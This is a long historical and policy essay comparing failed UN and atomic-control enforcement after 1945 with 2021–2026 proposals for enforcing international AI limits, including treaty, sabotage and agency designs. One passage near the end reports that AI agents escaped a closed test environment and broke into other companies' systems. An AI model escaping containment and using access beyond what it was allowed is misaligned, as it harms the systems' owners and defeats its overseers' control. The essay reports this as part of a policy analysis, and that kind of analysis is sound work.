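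North Korea tested this arrangement. In April 1993 the Board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the Council, which in May only urged it to cooperate. China opposed sanctions, and in 1994 the United States instead negotiated a freeze of the North Korean programme. The Council first imposed broad sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea exploded a bomb. By then the Council had had more than thirteen years' warning, much longer than the warning of less than a year that had worried Baruch.

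When the permanent members endorsed a nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015, they reversed the usual effect of the veto. The Council's earlier sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the agreement reported a serious violation, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote but not the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China disputed that the step was valid. Of all the later arrangements, this came closest to the penalties fixed in advance that Baruch had wanted. But it covered only one country, which had no veto, and it provided only for sanctions.

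In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites without asking the UN Security Council for authority. The IAEA Board had found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June. Israel, which had prepared its attack well before the vote, began bombing the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

### The Gulf War and the revival of Article 43

The end of the Cold War removed the quarrel that had stopped the Military Staff Committee. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the Council soon asked the navies enforcing its sanctions to use the Committee's machinery where appropriate. In November it authorised states to drive Iraq out by force. This second resolution does not mention the Committee, as the United Nations points out in its record of how it applied Articles 43 to 47 in these years. Levin reports that the United States had opposed putting the allied forces under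 the Committee's command. An American general led most of the Western troops.

The coalition that defeated Iraq in 1991 was an ad hoc group of willing states, which the Council authorised to use force in that one case under national command. It did more for atomic control than any earlier UN operation, though largely by accident, since it had gone to war over Kuwait. After the war, the Council ordered Iraq to give up all material usable in nuclear weapons. Inspectors then uncovered a large secret enrichment programme that the Agency's routine visits had missed. They had the powers to do this only because the coalition had won.

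In his June 1992 report, *An Agenda for Peace*, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali recommended that the Council try the Charter's own method and open negotiations on Article 43 agreements, with the Committee's support. He argued that forces ready on call might deter an aggressor simply by existing, but conceded that they might never be large enough to face a major army with modern weapons. Van Langenhove had similarly complained in 1947 that the planned force was fit only for use against smaller states.

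He did not expect such forces soon, so he also proposed peace enforcement units to restore broken ceasefires. Governments would volunteer the troops, train them at home and arm them more heavily than peacekeepers. Some delegations were interested, but others doubted that governments would hold soldiers on call or that the Secretary-General's staff could command them in battle.

A UN committee on peacekeeping endorsed the recommendation on Article 43. Russia, which had inherited the Soviet seat, proposed putting the article into effect and became its keenest supporter among the permanent members. Italy, Cyprus, Singapore and others also spoke in favour. The United States and Britain never publicly supported it, although some American leaders showed interest in a voluntary standby force. Moscow had held out against four other powers in 1947. It was willing to agree in the 1990s, but the Council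 still did not open negotiations. The Council held no formal meeting on the subject and removed it from its agenda in 1997.

### Coalitions in practice

The Council continued to authorise coalitions instead. Levin counts three full enforcement operations, in Korea, Kuwait and Libya, but the number depends on the definition, since the Council also let groups of states use force in Somalia, Haiti and elsewhere. The Council usually does not choose the participants. In 2011 it authorised any state to protect Libyan civilians after notifying the Secretary-General, and the governments that volunteered chose the targets and commanders.

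A coalition lets a government decide separately whether to join each war, and keeps its own officers in charge of its troops. Under an Article 43 agreement, it would have promised troops before knowing whom they would fight. But coalitions take longer to assemble, because the Council has to find new contributors each time, and it may not find enough. In 2023 it authorised a Kenyan-led mission to help the Haitian police against armed gangs. The mission reached only about 1,000 of its planned 2,500 personnel, and in September 2025 the Council authorised a larger force to take over. Two months later it approved a stabilisation force for Gaza, again with voluntary contributors and outside UN command.

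Countries that contribute troops but have no seat on the Council also have no vote on what their soldiers do. Article 44 would give them a say, but only if they had promised forces under Article 43. The Czech Republic once cited Article 44 to justify joining a Council debate on Liberia, where its personnel were serving. Since 1996 the Council has held regular meetings with countries that supply peacekeepers, where they can give their views but not vote.

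### Articles 43 to 47 in 2026

No state has yet concluded an Article 43 agreement. Levin argues that the articles probably still bind UN members, who have never agreed to end them. Political hostility does not make the articles permanently impossible to carry out, since relations improved in the 1990s, and the drafters of 1945 foresaw such hostility. Long disuse might count as tacit abandonment, but only if governments had stopped treating the articles as law, and Levin found no sign that they had. The African Union's example also weakens the argument from disuse, because it set up a standby force and still went on using coalitions.

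The Military Staff Committee still exists. Its rules require it to meet at least every two weeks, and it met 33 times in 2023. It discusses peacekeeping missions and visits conflict areas, and since 2022 it has sent the Council an annual report. In 2012 it gave the Council written advice on the African Union's mission in Somalia, some of which appears to have influenced the resulting resolution. In February 2024 it gave all ten elected members of the Council a standing invitation to its meetings, which Hodgson had requested without success in the 1940s. It has never directed a force, and UN staff in New York manage peacekeeping operations.

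Levin suggests that the Council could start negotiations on Article 43 by a procedural vote, which no permanent member can veto. But a permanent member could dispute that the vote was procedural and veto the decision on that question. Even if the negotiations began and governments signed the agreements, any permanent member could still veto the use of the troops.

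## Explanations of why states refused

Historians agree on what governments failed to create after 1945, but not on why. They disagree partly because they treat three separate decisions as one. A government could refuse to let others use force against it, refuse to supply troops for use against another country, or refuse to put its troops under foreign officers. The permanent members of the Security Council did not all make the same choices.

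### Three separate refusals

The Soviet Union was the most open in refusing to be subject to force, but the United States had taken the same position during the war. Geib (1974) recounts in *The Origins of the Soviet-American Conflict Over United Nations Peacekeeping* that Cordell Hull, Roosevelt's Secretary of State, told leading senators that Washington had proposed the veto for its own benefit. Hull thought the new organisation would have far too little public support without the veto. In December 1944 the State Department warned that abandoning great-power unanimity would alienate many sincere supporters and help the isolationists.

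Baruch's offer to give up the veto over atomic violations was therefore a real change, though Washington stood to lose less from it than Moscow did. Geib borrows the term "hidden veto" for the friendly majority on which the United States could rely. On a Council of eleven that needed seven votes, a country without a veto could still block a decision if four others also withheld their support, and the United States could normally expect to find four. In the Atomic Energy Commission of 1946, the Soviet Union could usually count only on Poland.

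The American offer also had limits. In September 1947 Marshall told the General Assembly that the United States would accept an end to the veto over both peaceful settlement and the admission of new members, but he did not include enforcement action.

None of the five refused outright to supply forces, and they mainly disagreed about the conditions on which they would contribute. They also differed over the size of the whole UN force. Geib gives the Soviet estimate as about 125,000 men, 600 bombers and 300 fighters, and the American estimate as 300,000 men, 1,250 bombers and 2,250 fighters. The British estimate of 1,200 aircraft was closer to the Soviet total of 900 than to the American total of 3,500.

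The major powers' positions on command were much more alike. According to Geib, they all rejected an autonomous force outside the veto as too great an infringement of national rights. Britain and France did want the Council to appoint separate land, sea and air commanders, but Hill points out in *The Military Staff Committee* that this would have given their own officers a bigger role.

| State | Being subject to force | Supplying forces | Accepting foreign command |
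|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Refused throughout | Agreed in 1947, if the five contributed equally | Only with its own commander over its troops |
| United States | Insisted on the veto in 1945; offered to waive it for atomic violations in 1946 | Agreed in 1947, but its Army wanted to lend few men | Only with its own commander over its troops; held the command itself in Korea |
| Britain | Defended the veto in 1945; voted to limit it in 1946 | Agreed in 1947 | Same condition in 1947; served under American command in Korea |
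| France | Voted to limit the veto in 1946 | Agreed in 1947, with a right of recall | Same condition in 1947; served under American command in Korea |
| China | Voted to limit the veto in 1946 | Agreed in 1947, with a right of recall | Same condition in 1947 |

### Distrust or national command

Levin contrasts two accounts of why the Military Staff Committee failed. The naval historian Eric Grove (1993) traces its disputes to Cold War politics. Soffer's *All for one or all for all* (1997) argues instead that the Committee failed because governments were unwilling to give up control of their national forces.

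If Soviet-American hostility was the cause, the disputes should have divided East from West and eased when the hostility ended. Most did divide that way. The Committee failed to agree fully on 16 of its 41 articles, and the Soviet Union was the only member holding out on 11 of those, including two that it accepted with conditions. Levin writes that Moscow feared troops at overseas bases would help encircle it. Geib traces such fears to the landings of Western and Japanese troops on Russian territory after the 1917 revolution and to two German invasions within thirty years.

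A change in Gromyko's arguments also supports Grove. At the close of the San Francisco conference in 1945, Gromyko quoted Stalin's demand that the new organisation have "the maximum quantity of armed forces" needed to suppress aggression. Stalin was thinking of a revived Germany. Two years later Gromyko wanted a small force, arguing that Germany and Japan had been defeated, but Germany had already surrendered when he quoted Stalin. The difference by 1947 was that a large UN force was more likely to serve American purposes.

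The timing fits Grove's explanation less well. Schnabel writes that few Americans realised the Cold War had begun until it was well under way. Yet by early 1946 Moscow and Washington had both insisted on the veto, Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme, and the American Joint Chiefs had decided against destroying their bombs. The explanation can still hold if distrust was older than the Cold War, as the Soviet experience of invasion suggests.

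The 1990s are harder to reconcile with that explanation. Russia then wanted to put Article 43 into effect, while the United States and Britain held back. We would expect this if Soffer's explanation were right, but it is not conclusive, because the United States also had less reason to promise troops than in 1947. It had learned from ad hoc coalitions that it could get the Security Council's authority and still keep command.

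Earlier evidence also supports Soffer. At the Teheran conference in 1943, Stalin doubted that Congress would let an international committee bind the United States, and in 1947 Ridgway wanted to lend only a small corps under an American general. Some historians go further, arguing that American leaders never meant to put their power under international control. Stephen Wertheim's book, the subject of ISSF's *Roundtable XXIII 20*, describes how wartime planners in 1941 imagined a world order run by the United States and Britain, then turned to a wider organisation when they realised that this would not appeal to the American public. In Wertheim's view, the organisation was meant to make American power legitimate. Gowan, writing in *New Left Review*, presents Franklin Roosevelt as a conscious follower of his expansionist cousin Theodore.

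The American proposal of 1947 for a force with 3,800 aircraft, most of them American, is consistent with either a wish to dominate the UN or a wish to make it effective. Wertheim persuaded some reviewers in the ISSF roundtable more than others. *The United States, the United Nations, and the Invention of Multinational Peace* (Davis 1998) takes a more favourable view of American policy and stresses how UN operations helped to stabilise the Cold War's most dangerous years. But those operations mostly kept the peace by consent, so they provide little evidence about whether Washington would have accepted a Council with its own means of coercion.

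Grove and Soffer differ more in emphasis than on the facts. The Soviet Union's quarrel with the other four stopped the talks at the stage of general principles. Reluctance to give up command would have mattered most at the next stage, when each government would have had to promise particular units and get its parliament to approve. Nobody knows whether the United States would have ratified an agreement if Moscow had accepted unequal contributions, because no agreement ever reached Congress.

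### World government or war

The historian Joseph Baratta considers the atomic talks from the standpoint of the world federalists, who wanted a world government with limited powers. Its laws would bind individuals directly, as American federal law does, so courts could deal with an offender without a war against a whole country. In his history of the movement, *The Politics of World Federation*, Baratta writes that the United States came closest to supporting such a government during the State Department's early planning for the UN in 1942 and 1943 and during the Baruch negotiations.

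According to Baratta (2024) in *Oppenheimer on Ending the Nuclear Arms Race*, Oppenheimer proposed a narrower version to Baruch, a "world government in the field of atomic energy". The Atomic Development Authority would hold sovereign powers in that field alone. The veto would not apply to its work, and the Charter would not need to change.

Acheson rejected this line of thought in mid-May 1946, when Baruch's team was looking for something stronger than a warning system. He saw only two ways to go further. Governments could bind themselves by treaty to make war on a violator, or they could create a world government. He thought the first meant little and the second meant nothing. He said that any government depends on the acceptance of about 95 per cent of its people and stops working if 20 per cent will not go along, and gave the British experience in Ireland, Palestine and India as examples.

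American support for federation was wider than Acheson's contempt suggests, but it was shallow. In 1949, 111 members of the House of Representatives, about a quarter of the chamber, sponsored a resolution to make world federation a fundamental aim of foreign policy. The resolution would only have expressed the opinion of Congress, without transferring any powers. There was no support in Moscow. Andrei Zhdanov, one of Stalin's closest colleagues, said in September 1947 that talk of world government masked American expansion. Baratta regrets that the State Department would not reconsider, but even if it had, supporters of federation would still have had to persuade the Soviet Union.

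Acheson's other alternative was a treaty to make war on a violator. Lippmann and the British government had both argued that nobody could coerce a great power without a major war. If this was the main obstacle, we would expect governments to have exempted the great powers and built a force to use against everyone else.

The veto exempted the great powers, and Hill reports that the planners believed it would keep any UN operation from becoming a war between them. Even the American estimate of 300,000 men was only about a fifth the size of the United States Army in mid-1946. But the governments did not build even a force of that size, although using it against a small state need not have started a world war. The danger of such a war explains well why the great powers would not be subject to force, but not why they never concluded agreements to supply contingents.

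A Soviet article of 1961, which Geib quotes, described the difficulty of creating an international army before general disarmament. An army stronger than those of the Soviet Union and the United States would mean "unprecedented 'supermilitarism'". A weaker one could act only against small countries, which would make the inequality between states permanent. The article was propaganda against a Western proposal, but Belgium's delegate had worried about the same problem in 1947.

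### The American monopoly and the order of steps

Gromyko's complaint about the stages of the atomic plan suggests another explanation, that the American monopoly made any order of steps unfair to someone. Baruch's order, as Carnegie Endowment (2005) summarises it, would have required Moscow to trust Washington until no other state could build a bomb, while Gromyko's would have required Washington to trust Moscow.

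Neither side changed its terms in the autumn of 1949, although the Soviet test that August should have made agreement easier if the American monopoly was the obstacle. The main Soviet concession on timing had come a year earlier, when Moscow proposed that a ban and controls take effect together. One test did not make the two countries equal, so this is imperfect evidence against the explanation. By 1962 both had large nuclear arsenals, and they again quarrelled over which weapons to remove first.

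Each side had an advantage that the other wanted to remove early, and the American atomic monopoly made this general problem worse. The United States relied on the bomb to make up for its shrinking army, as Wu notes, while Schnabel describes a Soviet army still close to its wartime strength.

Secrecy may have been a similar advantage for the Soviet Union. Urey (1948), in *Time for Union of the Free*, suggested that Moscow could not admit free inspection because inspectors would probably discover how weak the country was militarily. He stressed that this was a guess. His guess fits the Soviet offer of June 1947, which allowed periodic inspection of atomic plants but no general search of the country. But the Soviet Union also had a bomb programme, and the offer would have suited a government that wanted to hide one.

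### Whether Washington wanted a refusal

Soviet delegates described the Baruch plan as a device for preserving the American atomic monopoly, and some American historians have partly agreed. Gregg Herken argued in *The Winning Weapon* (1980) that American leaders, encouraged by Groves, greatly overestimated how long the monopoly would last. A government that expected to keep its lead for many years had little reason to bargain it away. Zaidi and Dafoe report a similar general view among historians, that Baruch was only weakly committed to international control.

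Larry Gerber, in a 1982 article in *Diplomatic History*, placed the plan within a wider American effort to build a liberal, capitalist world order. On this reading, American officials could sincerely regard their terms as generous even though Moscow was bound to reject them, since a closed, planned economy could not easily admit an international owner of its atomic industry. People still debate whether the United States seriously expected the plan to pass, according to the encyclopedia article *Baruch Plan*.

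The August 1946 meeting suggests that officials did not draft the plan in order to be refused. Baruch's staff were still trying to decide who should hold the bombs under a treaty, and they had no alternative ready if the talks failed. If they had wanted a refusal, one would expect private remarks hoping for it and little work on what to do if Moscow accepted. Contacts also continued outside the Commission. In November 1946, according to a cable in the Wilson Center collection, the American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith, indicated to a Soviet deputy foreign minister that Truman was interested in atomic control, and said he would like to meet Stalin.

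Other evidence is less flattering to Washington. Baruch pressed for a vote that he knew the Soviet Union would not support, and his government never gave a date for ending bomb production. Wu's study lists inattention to Soviet requirements and too much reliance on a technical plan among the distinctive features of American policy. This suggests that American officials would have welcomed Soviet acceptance of their terms but could comfortably accept a refusal. There is much better evidence for this than for the more serious charge of deliberate sabotage.

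The same charge applies to Moscow. The Digital Archive's introduction to its Soviet documents notes that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

Herken and Gerber disagree mainly about motive, since both describe a plan that would have preserved American leadership. A plainer, factual dispute is whether the two sides negotiated at all. According to a history reproduced by Atomic Archive, neither side "budged an inch" in the six months after Baruch's speech. This is wrong on at least two points. Molotov added international inspection to the Soviet proposals in November 1946, and the Commission's majority decided that the agency need not own the mines.

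Historians also differ over why Moscow wanted equal contributions to the Council's forces. Hill attributes the demand mainly to the Soviet Union's lack of certain equipment. Geib thinks limiting the size of the force may have been one aim, but reports that scholars disagree on whether it was the main one. Gromyko spoke of preventing domination by a few powers. Any of these motives would have led to the same Soviet text, so the draft articles cannot show which mattered most.

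### The plan without the veto demand

Baruch could have presented the Acheson-Lilienthal plan largely as it stood and left punishment to the Security Council, with the veto intact. This would have removed the most consistent Soviet objection, but probably would not have produced a treaty.

The Soviet Union had other reasons to refuse. According to OSTI, it said it abstained in December 1946 because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The Soviet plan of June 1947 kept the veto over punishment and left atomic plants in national hands. International ownership was the core of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, so Baruch could not have given up ownership without also giving up the danger signals.

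This judgement would be wrong if a Soviet paper from 1946 showed that Stalin would have accepted international ownership in return for keeping the veto. Holloway describes no such paper, and Gromyko's later recollections suggest that Stalin would have refused.

Dropping the demand might still have changed the politics of the refusal. In 1946 Gromyko could defend great-power unanimity, a principle Washington had championed a year earlier. Without that argument, he would have had to explain sooner why foreign engineers should not run Soviet plants. Baruch had promised Congress that he would disclose nothing without safeguards, which suggests that a treaty without penalties would have met some resistance in the Senate. It is hard to say how much, because most of the senators' complaints in 1946 concerned secrecy.

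### An offer before Hiroshima

The other much-discussed possibility is that the United States could have approached Stalin before it used the bomb, as several advisers wanted. On 30 September 1944 Bush and Conant urged Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, to seek an international agreement, because they expected the American lead to last only three or four years. Earlier that month Roosevelt and Churchill had rejected a similar appeal from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who wanted them to tell Moscow about the project before the weapon was ready. In July 1945 Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

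The best evidence for this counterfactual is that the Soviet crash programme began only after Hiroshima. An earlier offer would have reached Stalin before he had committed so much to building a bomb. The order of steps would also have been easier to negotiate, because before July 1945 nobody had a finished bomb to give up, although the United States already had the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

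But Soviet spies had been reporting on the project for years, and Stalin had approved a small atomic programme during the war. He would have learned little from an offer except that his allies were willing to tell him. Another obstacle would have been the Soviet insistence on the veto, which Gromyko was already defending at Dumbarton Oaks in autumn 1944.

Washington had little to offer in 1944. Wu dates the start of its deliberations on atomic policy to May 1945, under Stimson, and the consultants did not devise international ownership until early 1946. An approach in 1944 could have done little more than disclose the weapon and invite talks about it. Nobody had tested the weapon yet, and most members of Congress had never heard of it.

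Stalin never had to answer an early offer, so the case against making one is weaker than the case against a plan without the veto demand. An early offer might have reduced his suspicion and perhaps slowed his programme, but it would not have supplied anyone to act against a violator. The delegates at Dumbarton Oaks were discussing that problem for conventional weapons in the same weeks, and they postponed deciding who would command the forces.

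## Proposals to enforce limits on AI, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe studied the atomic negotiations for lessons about controlling powerful new technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI). They were impressed by how far the idea of international control had got. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, was offering to give them up on certain conditions. Some of the men behind the offer normally thought about foreign policy in terms of power, though their support did not last.

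Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer thinking or better diplomacy would have changed the result, because any order of steps favoured one side. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared the talks to a card game in which Moscow's only two cards were American ignorance of Soviet atomic research and of Soviet uranium. In his comparison, Washington wanted to see both cards before deciding whether to keep playing. Inspection is also risky, because inspectors who see enough to reassure a rival may also see enough to help it plan an attack.

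They side with Lippmann and Acheson on the veto, calling it "strategically irrelevant". They also warn against drawing too much from the outcome of the negotiations, which are a single case and might have ended differently after one large shock.

### The nuclear analogy and its critics

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. Their subjects range from the first attempts at atomic control to deterrence, international agencies and safety rules for power stations. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it, that software is hard to detect, and that people disagree about how dangerous AI is.

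Zaidi and Dafoe had already listed many of these differences, including one that makes enforcement especially difficult. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, so its government can then stop building them without losing much. They saw no such limit for AI. A government that is ahead might always gain by going further, which would make a promise to stop harder to keep.

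Hatz answers the critics by arguing that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases differ a good deal. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for rivalry between great powers, helps identify designs that are likely to fail, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study the history, but it is less useful for choosing a design, because people draw opposite lessons from the same events. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, think Moscow rejected the Baruch plan as an attempt to entrench American dominance, and expect rivals to reject any AI plan that does the same. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames reluctance to give up sovereignty. It treats the loss of sovereignty as largely symbolic and recommends making it politically easier to accept. But the loss would have been real, because foreign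 officials would have decided where the Soviet Union could build atomic power stations.

### Who finds a violation and who acts

Much of the writing on AI agreements concerns verification, according to Hatz, but an inspector's report does not by itself stop anyone. Proposals differ widely on what should happen after such a report. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would rely on rival states threatening to sabotage one another's most dangerous projects. Other writers would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, one of five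 arrangements that Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared in *Governing dual-use technologies*.

| Design | Who finds a violation | Who acts, and how | Who can block action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China jointly, or any member on its own evidence | Any member, by sanctions, sabotage, seizing chips or military strikes | The United States or China can block joint measures; nobody can block a member acting alone |
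| Mutual sabotage (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Each rival state, from its own intelligence | The same state, by sabotage, cyberattack or, in the last resort, missiles | Nobody, unless the target can defend itself |
| Agency on the atomic model (Wasil and colleagues) | The agency's board | The UN Security Council, by sanctions or force | Any permanent member |

None of these designs includes a standing international force, or even national contingents promised in advance.

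### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

An AI system acquires its abilities in training, when specialised chips repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, had already taken about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. They would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored building.

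The treaty would presume that anyone who broke these limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. As with the danger signals of 1946, nobody would have to prove what an illegal data centre was for.

A technical body would track chips and run inspections under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The Council would make all active decisions by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director could tighten a limit for up to 30 days without the Council's approval.

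Scher and colleagues proposed a procedure for challenge inspections. If American intelligence found what looked like a hidden data centre in China, the United States could demand an explanation within five days and request an inspection. If the Council approved, China would have to open the site within 24 hours, but approval would require China's vote, and China would also have to accept the inspectors. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. It is much weaker than the Convention against the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Washington could still learn something from a refusal, and both governments would keep using their own intelligence services to look for violations.

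The draft is enforced mainly through Article XII, "Protective Actions". If there is credible evidence that any state or group is trying to build superintelligence, a member may take whatever action is necessary and proportionate to stop it. Unless time is short, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the building. It must publicly state what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action.

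Scher and colleagues base the use of force on the right of self-defence against armed attack in Article 51 of the UN Charter, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in 1946. They are more careful than the Commission because they define what triggers force and limit the response. But a training run is even further from an armed attack than an unlicensed atomic plant was, and their draft agreement also allows attacks on countries that have not signed it.

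The Council would review each action afterwards. A finding against the attacker would probably need consensus, so neither the United States nor China could be condemned without its own consent. The promise not to retaliate is also weakest between these two countries, where it matters most. If China bombed an American data centre on evidence that the United States disputed, the United States would be unlikely to accept that the attack was measured.

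A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but only after removing or disabling its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues had in mind North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. They also mention stronger guarantees, such as giving each superpower a switch that could shut down the other's chips, or having both put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if a member withdrew. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had wanted to spread atomic plants across countries for a similar reason, but they would have kept some on each great power's own soil.

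The draft acknowledges that governments are not yet willing to sign the treaty, and outlines a path to it in stages, beginning with hotlines and declarations. The treaty therefore shows what committed supporters of control think they can ask for. It would require inspection of nearly every large computer in the world, but leave the use of force to whichever country decides to act.

### Sabotage without a treaty

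Hendrycks and colleagues think that states will disable a rival's project if it comes close to superintelligence, whether or not they have signed an agreement. The rival may lose control of the system or use it to dominate them, and either would be a disaster for them. Because every government can foresee this response, none will dare to race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

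The saboteur would begin by spying, then quietly corrupt the training data or bribe an insider. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that defence is impractical. A bunker deep enough to protect a large data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

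"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a voluntary pause because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and because states will break a treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force. It mentions an international consortium like the one in the Baruch plan, but notes that few policymakers have shown interest. The paper's own scheme, which relies on the threat of sabotage, would still benefit from some cooperation. Governments could agree on which acts would provoke sabotage, place data centres far from cities and admit inspectors to show that a site was harmless.

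This avoids the problem of the veto, since each state acts on its own judgement. But a mistaken intelligence report could start a war, and countries without good spies or hackers would have no protection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that such a regime would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. Governments could then threaten only missile attacks.

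The American atomic monopoly is a partial test of whether a state would use force to stop a rival from acquiring a decisive weapon. In the late 1940s the United States had the only atomic bombs and expected a hostile power to acquire them. General Spaatz favoured using force, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war. The United States never attacked. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this partly to public weariness with war and partly to planners not knowing where the Soviet plants were. The United States also had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and a strike would probably have led to a general war in which the Soviet army overran much of Europe.

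A rival might be quicker to act today, because large data centres are easier to find than Stalin's plants were and a cyberattack is a smaller step than an air raid. But both sides now have large nuclear arsenals, so the fear of a general war is stronger. The usual precedents for sabotage include the Allied operations against Germany's wartime atomic work and the cyberattacks on Iran and North Korea. None of those countries could have retaliated with a nuclear arsenal on the scale of Russia's or China's.

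### An atomic agency for AI

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea of an international AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The paper's draft treaty proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

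An "IAEA for AI" would depend on the Security Council, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does, and both leading countries in AI have a veto there. Hatz found that most studies of the idea also point out its limits, citing the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and the speed at which AI changes. Many therefore recommend combining parts of several institutions, though this does not settle who would order the use of force.

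The other agreements that Wasil and colleagues examined depend even more on consent. The United States and Russia supervised their strategic arms treaties through joint commissions that decided by consensus. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. When Syria used chemical weapons, the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights under the treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of the treaty until defectors revealed it.

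### The position in late 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to protect itself.

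A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By early August, Willison (2026) had counted 1,324 signatures. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi endorses the request and notes that it was not a call to slow down immediately.

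The signatories foresaw cooperation between countries, since they wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. But their request concerned the means of slowing down, and they did not specify what should happen to a country that refused or cheated, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had left sanctions to others.

In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from the legislators behind three state laws on advanced AI. They urged AI companies to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing their work. Such an agreement would be faster than a treaty, but a company that broke it would face only the penalties its competitors could impose.

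The two best-known proposals for legislation in autumn 2026 relied on American law. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor, but he opposed a general pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Congress has not passed it.

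An American law can be enforced with fines and prison sentences, far more than any UN body could threaten in 1946, but it has little power over a laboratory in China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. On that estimate, each wait of the length Amodei suggested would use up a third to a half of the American lead, so the United States could wait only two or three times unless China waited too.

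### Uranium and chips, 1946 and now

Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to uranium. In some ways they are easier to control, because they do not occur in nature, only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a large training run needs thousands. But chips give off no radiation, and large numbers are already spread around the world, so inspectors would have to find existing chips as well as count new ones.

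The amount of computing that a violator needs also keeps falling. Physics sets the mass of metal that a uranium bomb requires, but developers keep finding more efficient ways to train AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability drops to a third each year. At that rate, a system that once took 10^24 operations to train would take about 4 per cent as many after three years. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need two years for the original run but less than a month for the later one. The draft treaty would therefore restrict research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 researchers, which they consider few enough to watch.

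A government can recover a stolen kilogram of plutonium by seizing it, but anyone who obtains the weights of an AI system can copy them almost for free. Bombing the data centre where a company trained the system would achieve little if the weights were already elsewhere, so punishment has to come before training ends, or at least before the weights leave the data centre.

Enforcement is easier in one respect when private companies develop AI. Gromyko's plan for each state to punish its own citizens was no use against a government's own bomb programme. A government can, however, inspect an AI company, fine it or cut off its electricity, and may want to do so. National law could therefore deal with many violations without international action, but it would fail if a government protected the company or took over the project.

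AI is also part of ordinary life, whereas in 1946 nobody yet depended on atomic energy for power. The same chips can train a new system or run an existing one for millions of customers, so an inspector has to tell the two uses apart. A country that bombed or switched off a data centre might also stop the work of businesses and hospitals. Strict control of AI would therefore cause governments more disruption than atomic control would have in 1946, and citizens would notice it sooner.

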